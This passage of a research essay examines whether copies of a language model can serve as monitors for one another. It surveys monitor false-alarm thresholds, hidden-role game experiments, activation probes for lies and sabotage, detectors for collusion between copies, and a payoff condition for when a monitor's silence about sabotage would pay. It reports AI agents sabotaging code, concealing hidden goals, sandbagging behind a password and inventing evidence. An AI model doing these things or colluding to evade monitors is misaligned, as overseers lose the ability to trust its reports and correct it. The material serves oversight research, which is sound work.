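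To find out, a developer has to collect the monitor's scores on known bad sessions and on many innocent ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats the problem as finding the threshold that catches the most bad sessions while keeping false alarms within a budget. It also points out that the average false-alarm rate can meet the budget while the rate for particular groups of cases exceeds it. For example, if a monitor falsely flags 0.5% of sessions in nine-tenths of a developer's work and 5.5% in the remaining tenth, the average is 1%, but people doing the second kind of work face a false-alarm rate eleven times as high.

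Coarse scores cause another problem. If a monitor gives its highest score to 3% of innocent sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a saturation floor. A developer who can accept false alarms on only 1% of innocent sessions would have to pick among the top-rated sessions at random or use a monitor that makes finer distinctions. This limit doesn't affect a villager that only has to rank two players.

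### Why poor odds can still be useful

A list on which only 1 flag in 270 is genuine can still be useful, because the alternative is often to read sessions at random. If reviewers have time for about 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions, a random selection would contain about one bad act. The 1,000 sessions ranked most suspicious by the weaker monitor would contain about 4, and the stronger monitor's top 1,000 would contain about 37.

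Whether the reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of an airport baggage screener. A false alarm leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, whereas a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. Landy shows that the best threshold rises as the signal becomes rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms.

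If missing a bad act is 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, the two effects almost cancel in the example, and the best threshold is halfway between the average scores of innocent and bad sessions. At that threshold, the stronger monitor would catch 84% of bad acts, but reviewers would have to read about 16,000 innocent sessions. If a miss were no worse than a needless review, the same monitor should flag almost nothing and would catch less than 1% of bad acts.

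Few developers could review 16,000 sessions out of 100,000. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier set-up in which only 2% of an agent's records could go to expensive human review. It argues that review capacity, rather than a target for the share of flags that are genuine, determines the false-alarm rate. It also warns that benchmarks contain far more bad cases than real use does, so the share of genuine flags on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in deployment.

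According to Stanislaw and Todorov, once it became clear that radiologists disagreed partly because they applied different thresholds, they were told to examine every X-ray with a low threshold first and then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Similarly, a copy of a model could do the first check with a low threshold, and people or a more expensive check could then review the cases it flags with a high one.

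This argument applies to reviewing flagged sessions, not to blocking them automatically. A developer that blocked every flagged session would interrupt 999 innocent sessions to stop 4 bad ones with the weaker monitor, or 37 bad ones with the stronger monitor.

### What games make easier or harder

Games guarantee there is a liar, and many, including Mini-Mafia, force players to accuse someone. A suspicion much too weak to justify an alarm can therefore decide a vote. Grok caught a smaller share of liars in Carrot-Parsnip when the game might have no liar, which suggests that these conditions push game scores above what a monitor would achieve.

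An informed witness also raises scores, and in Mini-Mafia the effect is very large. With Grok 3 Mini as both the mafioso and the villager, the town won 92 of 100 games when the detective was also Grok, but only 28 when it was Llama 3.1 8B, which usually kept its role secret. A detective that hides what it knows may look guilty, so the town might do better with no witness than with one like Llama. Even so, the 37% catch rate in the second worked case comes from a game with an unusually good witness, which most monitors won't have.

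A monitor has more evidence to work with than a villager in the game. Costa and Vicente cut every message to 200 characters, and each player speaks twice, so the villager hears at most 800 characters from the two suspects. A monitor may have the code, a log of every command, test results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 when GPT-5 reviewed its own patches in a fresh conversation, which under the equal-variance formula means catching about 83% of failing patches at a 1% false-alarm rate. The failing patches contained errors rather than planned deceptions, but the result suggests that better evidence could more than make up for the lack of a witness.

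Instructions also affect performance, in ways that are hard to predict. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of about 12, the models' deception scores under the two prompts had a correlation of only about 0.5. They ran this check only for deception, but if detection is similarly sensitive, a model's rank as a villager may not predict its rank as a monitor with completely different instructions.

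Motives for lying may also differ between the game and deployment, and it isn't clear whether this would make lies easier or harder to detect. Players lie because a prompt gives them a hostile role. A model that lied for its own reasons might lie more carefully, or it might leave different traces. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue between language models, draws partly on earlier research on deception for the features it measures, but cautions that this research doesn't validate them as measures of deception by language models.

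Developers also can't learn from games how often a model would choose to misbehave, because the experimenter decides how many liars there are. The figure of 1 bad session in 1,000 has to come from another source, and the share of flags that are genuine depends heavily on it. If only 1 session in 10,000 were bad, about 1 in 270 of the stronger monitor's flags would be genuine, instead of 1 in 28.

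### The age of the tested models

Most of the self-play results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Mini. AmongUs-X, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the main exception.

Newer models have played other social games, but the results don't show how well a model detects lies told by its own copies. *Agent Island* ranks 49 models by their results in 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin, with a skill score of 5.64 against 3.10 for GPT-5.2 in second place. The score measures how well a model does against rivals, and GPT-5.5 could outperform them whether or not it could tell when another GPT-5.5 was lying. Self-play measurements of lie detection are hard to find for GPT-5.5 or newer models.

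General ability is a poor guide to the missing results, since in Mini-Mafia the inexpensive Grok 3 Mini was a better detector than Claude Opus 4.1.

### An innocent agent voted out

In March 2026, several newer models played a hidden-role game in the AI Village while working together on real software. The AI Village is a project in which AI agents share a group chat and each have a computer, internet access and a lasting memory. The 12 agents ran on a mix of models, so this was not self-play.

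In AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), agents built a role-playing game for web browsers. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to add "Easter eggs" to the game, meaning anything the organiser could recognise as a reference to an egg. An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed, with a limit of four meetings a day in total. The agents then had five minutes to discuss and vote, and a tie removed nobody. An agent voted out had to stop work until the next day.

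These rules are closer to monitoring than those of most hidden-role games. The agents could inspect one another's code, and they didn't have to accuse anyone. With 12 dice, there would be no saboteur on about one day in nine. Saboteurs were still far more common than in the worked example, averaging two a day.

On the first day, GPT-5 had technical problems and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that by the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 had become convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word "EGG" in them. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 responded apologetically, although it was never a saboteur.

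The vote stopped GPT-5 from working for the rest of the day. The rules also delayed any correction, because agents that had been voted out didn't reveal their roles until a debriefing shortly before the end of the day. A developer that let monitors suspend an agent without human review would risk losing work in the same way.

The unanimous vote added little to the evidence because the agents had all seen GPT-5's silence and heard DeepSeek's claim, so their votes were far from independent. Monitors with correlated errors have the same problem, and here it was worse because the agents could also persuade one another. An accusation with a specific finding may look stronger than a vague suspicion, but this finding was false. A reviewer would have to check the script itself instead of counting how many agents agreed. GPT-5's apology wasn't a reliable sign of guilt either.

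Ordinary mistakes also caused suspicion. Tekofsky reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 invented a die roll, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slips in the group chat, and Gemini 2.5 made mistakes in a code review. The more capable agents could mistake errors like these for sabotage. In one case Haiku's intent was clear, because it announced its sabotage plan in the chat.

A copy has the same general ability as the agent it watches, so it might be less likely to mistake ordinary weaknesses for malice. But the research on shared errors suggests it might also excuse them too readily. Equal ability wouldn't have helped with GPT-5's silence, which came from a technical fault that could affect any instance.

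The agents did catch some real saboteurs. The group detected egg references from four models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made an undetected reference on a second attempt, after learning from earlier failures. Most game experiments start every game from scratch, so they don't measure this kind of learning. A catch rate measured on first attempts could overstate how well a fixed monitor would do against agents that remember earlier attempts.

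In one case, a copy of a model may have helped catch another copy. According to AI Digest's summary, an agent called Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) wrote the scanning program that flagged sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5. A language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible errors. If the summary is right, the case shows that one copy can build a tool that exposes another. But the program searched the code for forbidden words, so the case doesn't show that the copy could recognise the other's deception by reading its work.

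## What makes a copy a better detector

Copies of a model often miss each other's lies in conversation, but a developer can improve on this by training the model to detect lies, asking it directly whether an earlier answer was honest, or reading its internal activations instead of its words. Reading activations has produced the highest scores so far, but those scores vary widely by type of lie.

### Training the detectors

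Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to play the crew in a simple version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. When the reward was for winning, even a model that could already identify impostors soon lost the ability and voted as if at random. Winning is an unreliable sign of a good vote, since a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others were right.

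Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two signals. Before the discussion and after each message, the game prompts every living crewmate for the vote it would cast. One signal, the listening signal, trains the crewmate to give the real impostor a higher probability *p* by reducing the penalty −ln(*p*), which is 1.39 when *p* is 25% and 0.11 when it is 90%.

The speaking signal rewards a crewmate whose message improves the crew's predictions:

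reward = *B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message)

*B* is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the real impostor. If three crewmates assign it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards, the speaker earns the increase in *B*, which is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5.

Before training, the model won less than 20% of its games. Crews trained with both signals won twice as often as crews trained only to win, and more than three times as often as an untrained model over four times the size. The listening signal accounted for most of the improvement over training only to win. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a monitor reading a record has to interpret it but not persuade other players. However, crews can also win by finishing their tasks, so the increase in wins doesn't show how much more often they accused the right player.

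The researchers then trained impostors against the crew, reversing the speaking reward so that an impostor gained by drawing suspicion away from itself. The two sides took turns adapting. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run. Impostors learned to accuse their accusers and imitate how crewmates talked, and crewmates that hadn't witnessed a killing sometimes believed them. Training therefore gave a lasting improvement, but the crew still lost almost half its games.

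Training copies together can also produce a false success. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped speaking and voted out the only player who talked. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an impostor that knew the convention. Keeping one crewmate's weights fixed prevented this. Crewmates also made up evidence against the real impostor, because the speaking reward depends on whether a message is convincing, not whether it is true. A monitor trained this way might flag the right session but give invented reasons, which would mislead anyone reviewing it.

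### Whether the deceiver improves too

If a developer trains a model to detect lies and then uses the new weights for both the agent and its monitor, the training changes the agent as well as the monitor. The Among Us experiment doesn't measure this effect, because the impostors had separately trained weights.

The deceiver may improve, because the crew's speaking reward and the impostor's are the same quantity with opposite signs. A model that learns which messages direct suspicion at one player has therefore learned much of what an impostor needs. Learning to listen helps less directly with lying, but a model that knows which signs give liars away could avoid them. In LieCraft, models that were better at accusing defectors tended to be better at sabotage.

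A developer can avoid the problem by training only the monitor. The monitor would no longer be an exact copy, but it would keep roughly the same general ability. The agent would learn nothing from the training. The developer would have to repeat the training for each new model, using cases where it already knew who was lying.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested whether Claude models can identify their own dishonest answers in five settings. They define a lie as a statement the model believes is false. Where they could, they checked the model's belief by asking the same question without the pressure to lie.

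| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| MASK | States a falsehood because its assigned role encourages it |
| Harm Pressure | Answers incorrectly when the user seems to want to cause harm |
| Password Lock | Solves maths problems properly only if the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an instruction written in cipher and denies knowing about it |
| Auditing game | Pursues a hidden objective and conceals it when asked |

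The first two settings use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The other three use models that had further training to lie or conceal something.

The researchers quoted each exchange to the model and asked whether it contained falsehoods. The model's average AUROC was 0.82. A version given extra honesty training on unrelated examples averaged 0.88. Under the equal-variance formula, these scores correspond to catching roughly 15% and 25% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

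A model that reads its own answer as a quotation is in the same position as a second copy reading it. Quoting the exchange generally worked better than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their own work more strictly in a fresh context. Telling the model that it had written the text didn't improve the results.

In the cipher setting, a copy could have one advantage over an outside monitor because it has had the same training and can read the hidden instruction. A different model might be unable to read the instruction, and then it couldn't tell that the denial was false.

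Password Lock shows how uncertain the labels can be. The model identified false solutions with an AUROC of 0.87, which suggests that it could often tell they were wrong. But when Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, that message pointed out an error after 77% of incorrect solutions and 40% of correct ones. The models trained to lie had not been trained to defend their lies when acting as lie detectors, so there is no particular reason to expect that the copies behind these scores covered for the original.

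The honesty training also raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Shared weights are an advantage here, because if a developer used the retrained weights for both agent and monitor, the agent should lie less and the monitor should catch more of the remaining lies.

### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. To train a probe, researchers run the model on honest and deceptive examples, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. In the simplest kind,

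P(deceptive) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. Once the researchers have fitted *w* and *b*, scoring a new text takes almost no compute compared with having a second model read it.

One probe works for every copy because copies share the weights that determine what each activation responds to. Their contexts change the values of the activations but not how the model encodes information in them. A different model may have a different number of activations and encode the same information differently, so it normally needs its own probe. Even a copy retrained as a monitor might need one.

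Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes on Phi-4 in their Among Us games. They recorded 5,120 activations from the middle of the model for each of the last ten tokens in an example. They trained the best probe on text from outside the game, produced under instructions to be honest or dishonest. It scored an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, measured against labels that GPT-4o mini assigned to the players' outputs.

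When the probe covered only the player's action, without its private reasoning or instructions, AUROC was 0.98 for speech but 0.65 for all actions, 77% of which were not speech. Walking into a room is the same act whether a player is going there to work or to kill. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to catching about 4% of deceptive actions, compared with about three-quarters at 0.98. This gap is serious because AmongUs-X suggests that many of the impostors' wins come from how they move and survive, not from what they say.

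When the probe also covered the player's private reasoning, its score for actions of all kinds rose to 0.95. But text other than the action may reveal who is an impostor, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might be detecting a player's role instead of deception.

Researchers also tried to make impostors more honest by changing activation signals linked with honesty. In Llama 3.3, one such signal distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But small changes to the signals had no visible effect on impostors, and large ones made them hallucinate. Developers may therefore be able to detect deception with a signal that they can't use to correct it.

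### Probes on sabotage and hidden goals

An agent can carry out sabotage without making a statement that a probe could recognise as false, but developers can work around this by adding a question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for. They filled in the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no", and compared the probe's scores for the two. If the agent had just carried out sabotage, "no" would be a false statement.

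The probes were trained on about 163,000 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material. In the 14 scenarios of SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by agents, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read text. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

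Hollinsworth and colleagues also had each of the three largest agent models monitor transcripts of its own work, as developers would do with a copy. For all three, the best probe flagged more sabotage than the copy did at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the copies, because they didn't see the agent's private reasoning. Monitors from commercial providers weren't a good test either, because the providers blocked many of the requests.

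Probes can also work when the text is no help, such as when two models both deny having a particular hidden goal and only one denial is true. In tests on eight models trained to pursue a goal and deny it, the probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five, but only 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 on the others. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a falsehood, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

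One of these models shows a limit on using a single probe for every copy. It promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. With those instructions, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when the user is a free user. If so, a developer could question a copy in a test environment, find no sign of deception, and then deploy another copy that behaves differently.

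### Probes that fail on new lies

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results. It used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open-weight models told. On Llama 3.3, a probe trained on one kind of lie had an average AUROC of 0.98 on that kind and 0.73 on the others. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test sets, the probe did worse than chance, rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

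The researchers tried to find a more general signal by having each model play honest and deceptive characters. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the two averages to score new answers. On Llama, this method raised the average score on other kinds of lies to 0.92. On Qwen2.5-72B, it scored 0.45, while an ordinary probe scored 0.56. A second set of prompts made Qwen stay in character far more often, but the score barely changed.

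Some of the apparent success came from wording. One version of the method flagged 88% of the lies in which Llama denied knowing an answer, nearly all of them plain denials. But it also flagged 95% of honest denials, so it was responding to the phrase rather than the lie. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

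Training data probably explains part of the difference from *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as they added examples, up to the full set. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues raised the average score on unfamiliar lies from 0.73 to 0.85 by training a probe on five kinds of lie together instead of one. The choice of layer also matters. For lies about knowledge, a probe scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40, whereas the *Telling FIBS* probes used activations from six depths. The poor results on Qwen2.5 needn't apply to the whole Qwen family, since the *Telling FIBS* probes worked well on larger Qwen3.5 models.

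The studies also disagree about whether probes beat direct questions. Wang and colleagues got better results by asking the model than by using probes trained on true and false statements. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner of one part of a lie-detection competition used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, even though entrants could also use activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes did better than asking at detecting sabotage. Asking may work best when the lie is a single answer that the model can recognise as false, while a broadly trained probe may work better when the evidence is spread over many actions. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

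### Using a probe on a different model

If a probe trained on one model worked on another, a developer could train it on a trusted model whose honesty was easier to establish. Nyoma (2026) tested this in *Rift* with three small models from different families. Their activations can't be compared directly, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on these similarities for one model had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the others.

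But the prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have been detecting length rather than lies. After Nyoma matched the lengths, probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with scores of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer collapsed or reversed in pairings with the third model, Phi-3, where one score fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The added filler text may have disrupted Phi-3. The tests used only 24 facts and models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, so they give a developer little reason to rely on a probe from another model.

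### Signs of collusion between copies

Because copies encode information in the same way, researchers can compare their activations directly. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) compared activations to look for collusion in groups of four copies. In half the runs, two of the copies had private instructions to work together against the group's task.

The researchers used a method that turns a model's activations into a list of words it is disposed to say. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding copies had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 when honest instructions replaced the collusive ones. The colluding pair shared such a word that neither of the other copies had in 35 of 50 runs with collusion, compared with 4 of 50 runs without it.

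The detector scores each pair of copies by how strongly the two share a concept, minus how strongly they share it, on average, with the other two copies. The subtraction removes ideas that the task has given every copy, and the method needs no labelled examples of collusion. Averaged over four models, it detected runs with collusion with an AUROC of 0.921, while probes trained on labelled examples scored 0.993. The detector's score rose from 0.78 after one round of conversation to 0.92 after three.

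Both methods did much worse when the copies had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. The new detector fell to 0.519, almost chance, and the trained probes fell to 0.729. Two honest reviewers share ideas because they do the same job, so the detector can mistake their similarity for collusion. These runs also gave the detectors only one observation of each copy, which may account for some of the drop. An agent and its monitor also have different roles, so the high scores for copies with equal roles are weak evidence that these methods could detect collusion between them.

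### What a text monitor and a probe each miss

A copy that reads text and a probe that reads activations both miss honest mistakes. The copy tends to share the mistakes, and the activations contain no lie for the probe to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs. An agent fooled by a prompt injection could get past both detectors because it, too, is honestly mistaken.

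Both also have trouble with statements that are true but misleading, which liars in hidden-role games use far more often than falsehoods. The *Telling FIBS* probes target only statements the model believes are false. Asking the agent whether it did anything unrequested can let the probes detect hidden conduct, but someone has to think of the right question.

A probe can catch some falsehoods that a model has learned to repeat and that a copy would accept, provided that the model has information that contradicts them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which such models often answer falsely. They expect monitors with the same training not to object, but their probes distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

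A probe also can't be persuaded by an excuse, as METR's monitors were when they explained away behaviour they had described correctly. However, wording can mislead it, as the honest denials on Liars' Bench show. It also returns a number without a reason, whereas a copy can point to the suspicious line in a program, which gives a human reviewer something to check even if the copy's explanation is wrong.

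A probe doesn't depend on the monitor's cooperation, which may be the most useful difference for a developer worried about misaligned copies. A probe on the agent would give the same score even if the monitor recognised sabotage and approved it. Nyoma leaves open whether further training could teach a model to suppress the signals a probe detects, so a developer would have to keep retesting the probe as the model changed.

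## Whether copies that notice would stay silent

Even a monitor that catches every lie is useless if it doesn't report them. But staying silent on purpose requires more of a monitor than missing a lie does, and hidden-role games test very little of what it requires.

### What collusion requires

Suppose one copy of a model sabotages a program and another copy reviews the change. The reviewer colludes only if it

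1. notices the sabotage,
2. believes that the copy responsible shares its aims,
3. expects silence to be the choice that copies in this position make, and
4. prefers silence to reporting.

A monitor could notice sabotage by another copy and still doubt that the copy shares its aims. A prompt injection might have fooled that copy, or a user might have told it to cause harm. The monitor's choice also depends on what it expects other copies to do, because its silence achieves little alone. If a second monitor reports the same act, the sabotage fails and the first monitor's silence looks suspicious. The saboteur, too, has little reason to take the risk unless it expects silence.

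The four requirements for collusion probably aren't independent, so collusion may be more likely than the list makes it sound. If shared aims, the expectation of silence and the preference for silence were independent and each held half the time, all three would hold together 12.5% of the time. If a single flaw in training produced all three, they would hold together 50% of the time, and the flaw would affect every copy.

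A model with self-attribution bias rates its own work too favorably, so it can be a lenient monitor even without shared aims or a strategy.

Hidden-role games mainly measure whether a model notices deception, because they reward a player who spots a liar for accusing it. When Grok 3 Mini played Mini-Mafia against copies of itself, the town won 92 of 100 games, which suggests that Grok can usually tell which copy is lying. The games don't show whether Grok would still accuse that copy if it had more to gain by staying silent.

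A model that deliberately protects another could also look like one that failed to detect it. In The Traitors, GPT-4o's faithful players voted for traitors so rarely that they could have appeared to be protecting them. The rules gave them no reason to do so, and persuasive lies are a more likely explanation. Researchers could check by privately asking players whom they suspect, as MafiaScope does, and seeing whether those who suspect a traitor vote for someone else.

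Games with several deceivers come closer to collusion because the deceivers are partners who win or lose together. The main results from these games cover how often honest players or whole groups found a deceiver, but researchers could also measure how deceivers treated one another. In the ten-player Mafia game, where votes are public, a mafioso voting at random among the other nine players would choose its partner 11% of the time. A much lower rate would suggest that it was protecting its partner.

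A higher rate would be harder to interpret, because a mafioso may try to look innocent by voting against a partner who is already sure to be eliminated. Even clear evidence that mafiosi protect their partners would show only that copies can carry out a shared hostile role when the rules assign one. A monitor is assigned the opposite role and would have to abandon it to protect another copy.

A game could test this more directly by giving the detector a reason to stay silent. For example, the detector might earn more points when the deceiver survives, but lose points if an organiser finds out it stayed silent. Researchers could then compare how often it stays silent when the deceiver is a copy and when it is a different model.

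### Choosing alike without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling used the idea of a focal point to explain how people settle on the same choice without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. If both chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100, and two people who chose at random among those three would match a third of the time.

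The researchers tested more than 20 language models on problems of this kind. Their main comparison used seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One instruction was simply to pick an option, another was to guess what a partner would pick, and a third was to try to match the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders. The researchers then calculated

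coordination score = *m* × Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of answers and *n*ⱼ is the number of answers for option *j*. Without *m*, the formula gives the probability that two randomly selected answers match. Multiplying by *m* makes the chance level 1 for any number of options. On a question with five options, the highest possible score is 5.

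| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Both groups of models did much better than chance, and generally at least as well as people. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means two answers match half the time, compared with 20% for random choices.

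Each column of models pools answers from one family, either three large Llama models or two large Qwen models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models from the three companies, coordination was weaker, and people clearly beat the models on the Nottingham questions when trying to guess or match. They report that people also beat the single families there, which doesn't fit the averages in the table. None of these results are for copies of a single model, which would presumably match at least as often.

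The models failed most clearly on questions where people relied on culture or common sense:

- Asked to choose among five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when they tried to coordinate, whereas the models split between two answers.
- Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help when the order changes.
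- Given the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.
- Given five things to win, people chose money and scored 4.33 when trying to match. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-oss models reason longer, coordination stayed about the same or got worse. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Prompting models to think like a person from the relevant city did improve their scores, enough to match or beat people.

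Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests partly conflict, as a monitor's and an agent's might. Two players separately decide who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The researchers paired the models' choices with recorded choices by students. GPT-oss-120B and a student earned a combined payoff of about 61, compared with about 51 for two people and about 47 for a student and the smaller GPT-oss-20B. The larger model rarely claimed a disk that the other player also claimed.

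In a last experiment, models saw terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and predicted where each hiker was found. Prompts about landmarks and likely routes barely helped overall. The best prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near an obvious feature. The experiment tests whether a model can anticipate a person's behaviour, so it has little bearing on how copies of a model would treat one another.

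The results from models that weren't trying to coordinate may be the most informative for monitoring. People's scores rose a lot when they tried to match, from 1.12 to 1.85 in Amsterdam, but the Llama models' scores rose only from 2.02 to 2.24. Most of the models' agreement seems to come from similar default choices rather than from reasoning about a partner. Two monitors that both stay silent may therefore have defaulted to the same verdict, so their agreement alone is weak evidence of collusion.

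Silence also may not be the focal point. Training usually teaches a model to answer monitoring questions honestly, and its instructions are to report, so reporting may be the more natural choice for copies that can't communicate with one another. Silence would become the focal point only if the copies expected one another to ignore those instructions.

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) found that isolated instances coordinated better within a model family than across families, and that most did much worse when they had to be inconspicuous.

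### When silence would pay

Suppose a monitor notices sabotage, believes the saboteur shares its aims, and expects other copies to stay silent. It may still report the sabotage, because the case could be a test.

Let *q* be the probability that the monitor gives to the case being real and not a test. *B* is what it gains from silence if the case is real, and *C* is what it loses if the case is a test and the developer catches it staying silent. If reporting counts as zero, silence pays when

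*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*

which is the same as *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, silence pays only above *q* = 0.8. A monitor that is 70% sure the case is real expects to gain 0.7 from silence and lose 1.2, so it should report. At 90%, it expects to gain 0.9 and lose 0.4, so it should stay silent.

A developer can lower *q* by planting tests, and it may not need many. If 100 out of 100,000 sessions contain real sabotage, adding 25 convincing tests brings the share of real cases among apparent sabotage down to 80%. With more than 25, silence would be a bad bet in this example. But tests only help if the monitor can't tell them from real cases. If it recognised half of them, it could report those and ignore them when judging the rest, so the developer would need more than 50.

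Checking real cases also helps. The condition assumes that nobody discovers the monitor's silence when the sabotage is real. If the developer discovers it with probability *r* and the monitor then loses *C* instead of gaining *B*, silence pays only when

*q*[(1 − *r*)*B* − *rC*] > (1 − *q*)*C*

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, a 10% chance of discovery raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.89. At 20% or more, the monitor gains nothing by staying silent, even if it is certain that the case is real. The check could be a human review or a probe on the agent, as long as it doesn't depend on the monitor's cooperation.

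However, collusion is hard to detect when monitors are weak. If honest monitors miss 35% of bad acts, the developer can't treat one missed test as proof of collusion. If a monitor also covered up enough acts it did notice to raise its miss rate to 45%, the developer would need about 145 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. *C* may therefore be small for any single decision. Making monitors better at noticing bad acts would make collusion easier to detect, because honest misses would be rare.

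Nobody knows what *B* and *C* would be for a real model. If the sabotage were worth 25 times as much to a monitor as avoiding getting caught, the monitor would do better to stay silent whenever *q* was above about 4%, and only a very large number of tests would change that. Researchers can use the condition to see which safeguards matter, but not to predict how often a model would collude.

The condition also makes a large assumption, which is that aims are stable across copies, so that a monitor has good reason to expect the agent to share its aims. Copies with different contexts may not have the same aims. One of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seemed to have its hidden goal only when its instructions described an enterprise customer. If a monitor and an agent have different instructions, one might have a goal that the other lacks.

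The other assumption is that the monitor reasons strategically, considering whether the case is a test and what other copies will do. Models may follow habits instead. The GPT-oss models didn't coordinate better when they reasoned for longer, but the questions in those experiments had no consequences for the models. A misaligned model with a lot at stake might reason more carefully.

### A private channel between copies

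Teams of AI agents offer more direct evidence of collusion than games do, because the agents are supposed to be on the same side. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on team tasks. Their environments include assigning software tickets to engineers, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents talk before choosing their actions, and the aim is the highest total score for the team.

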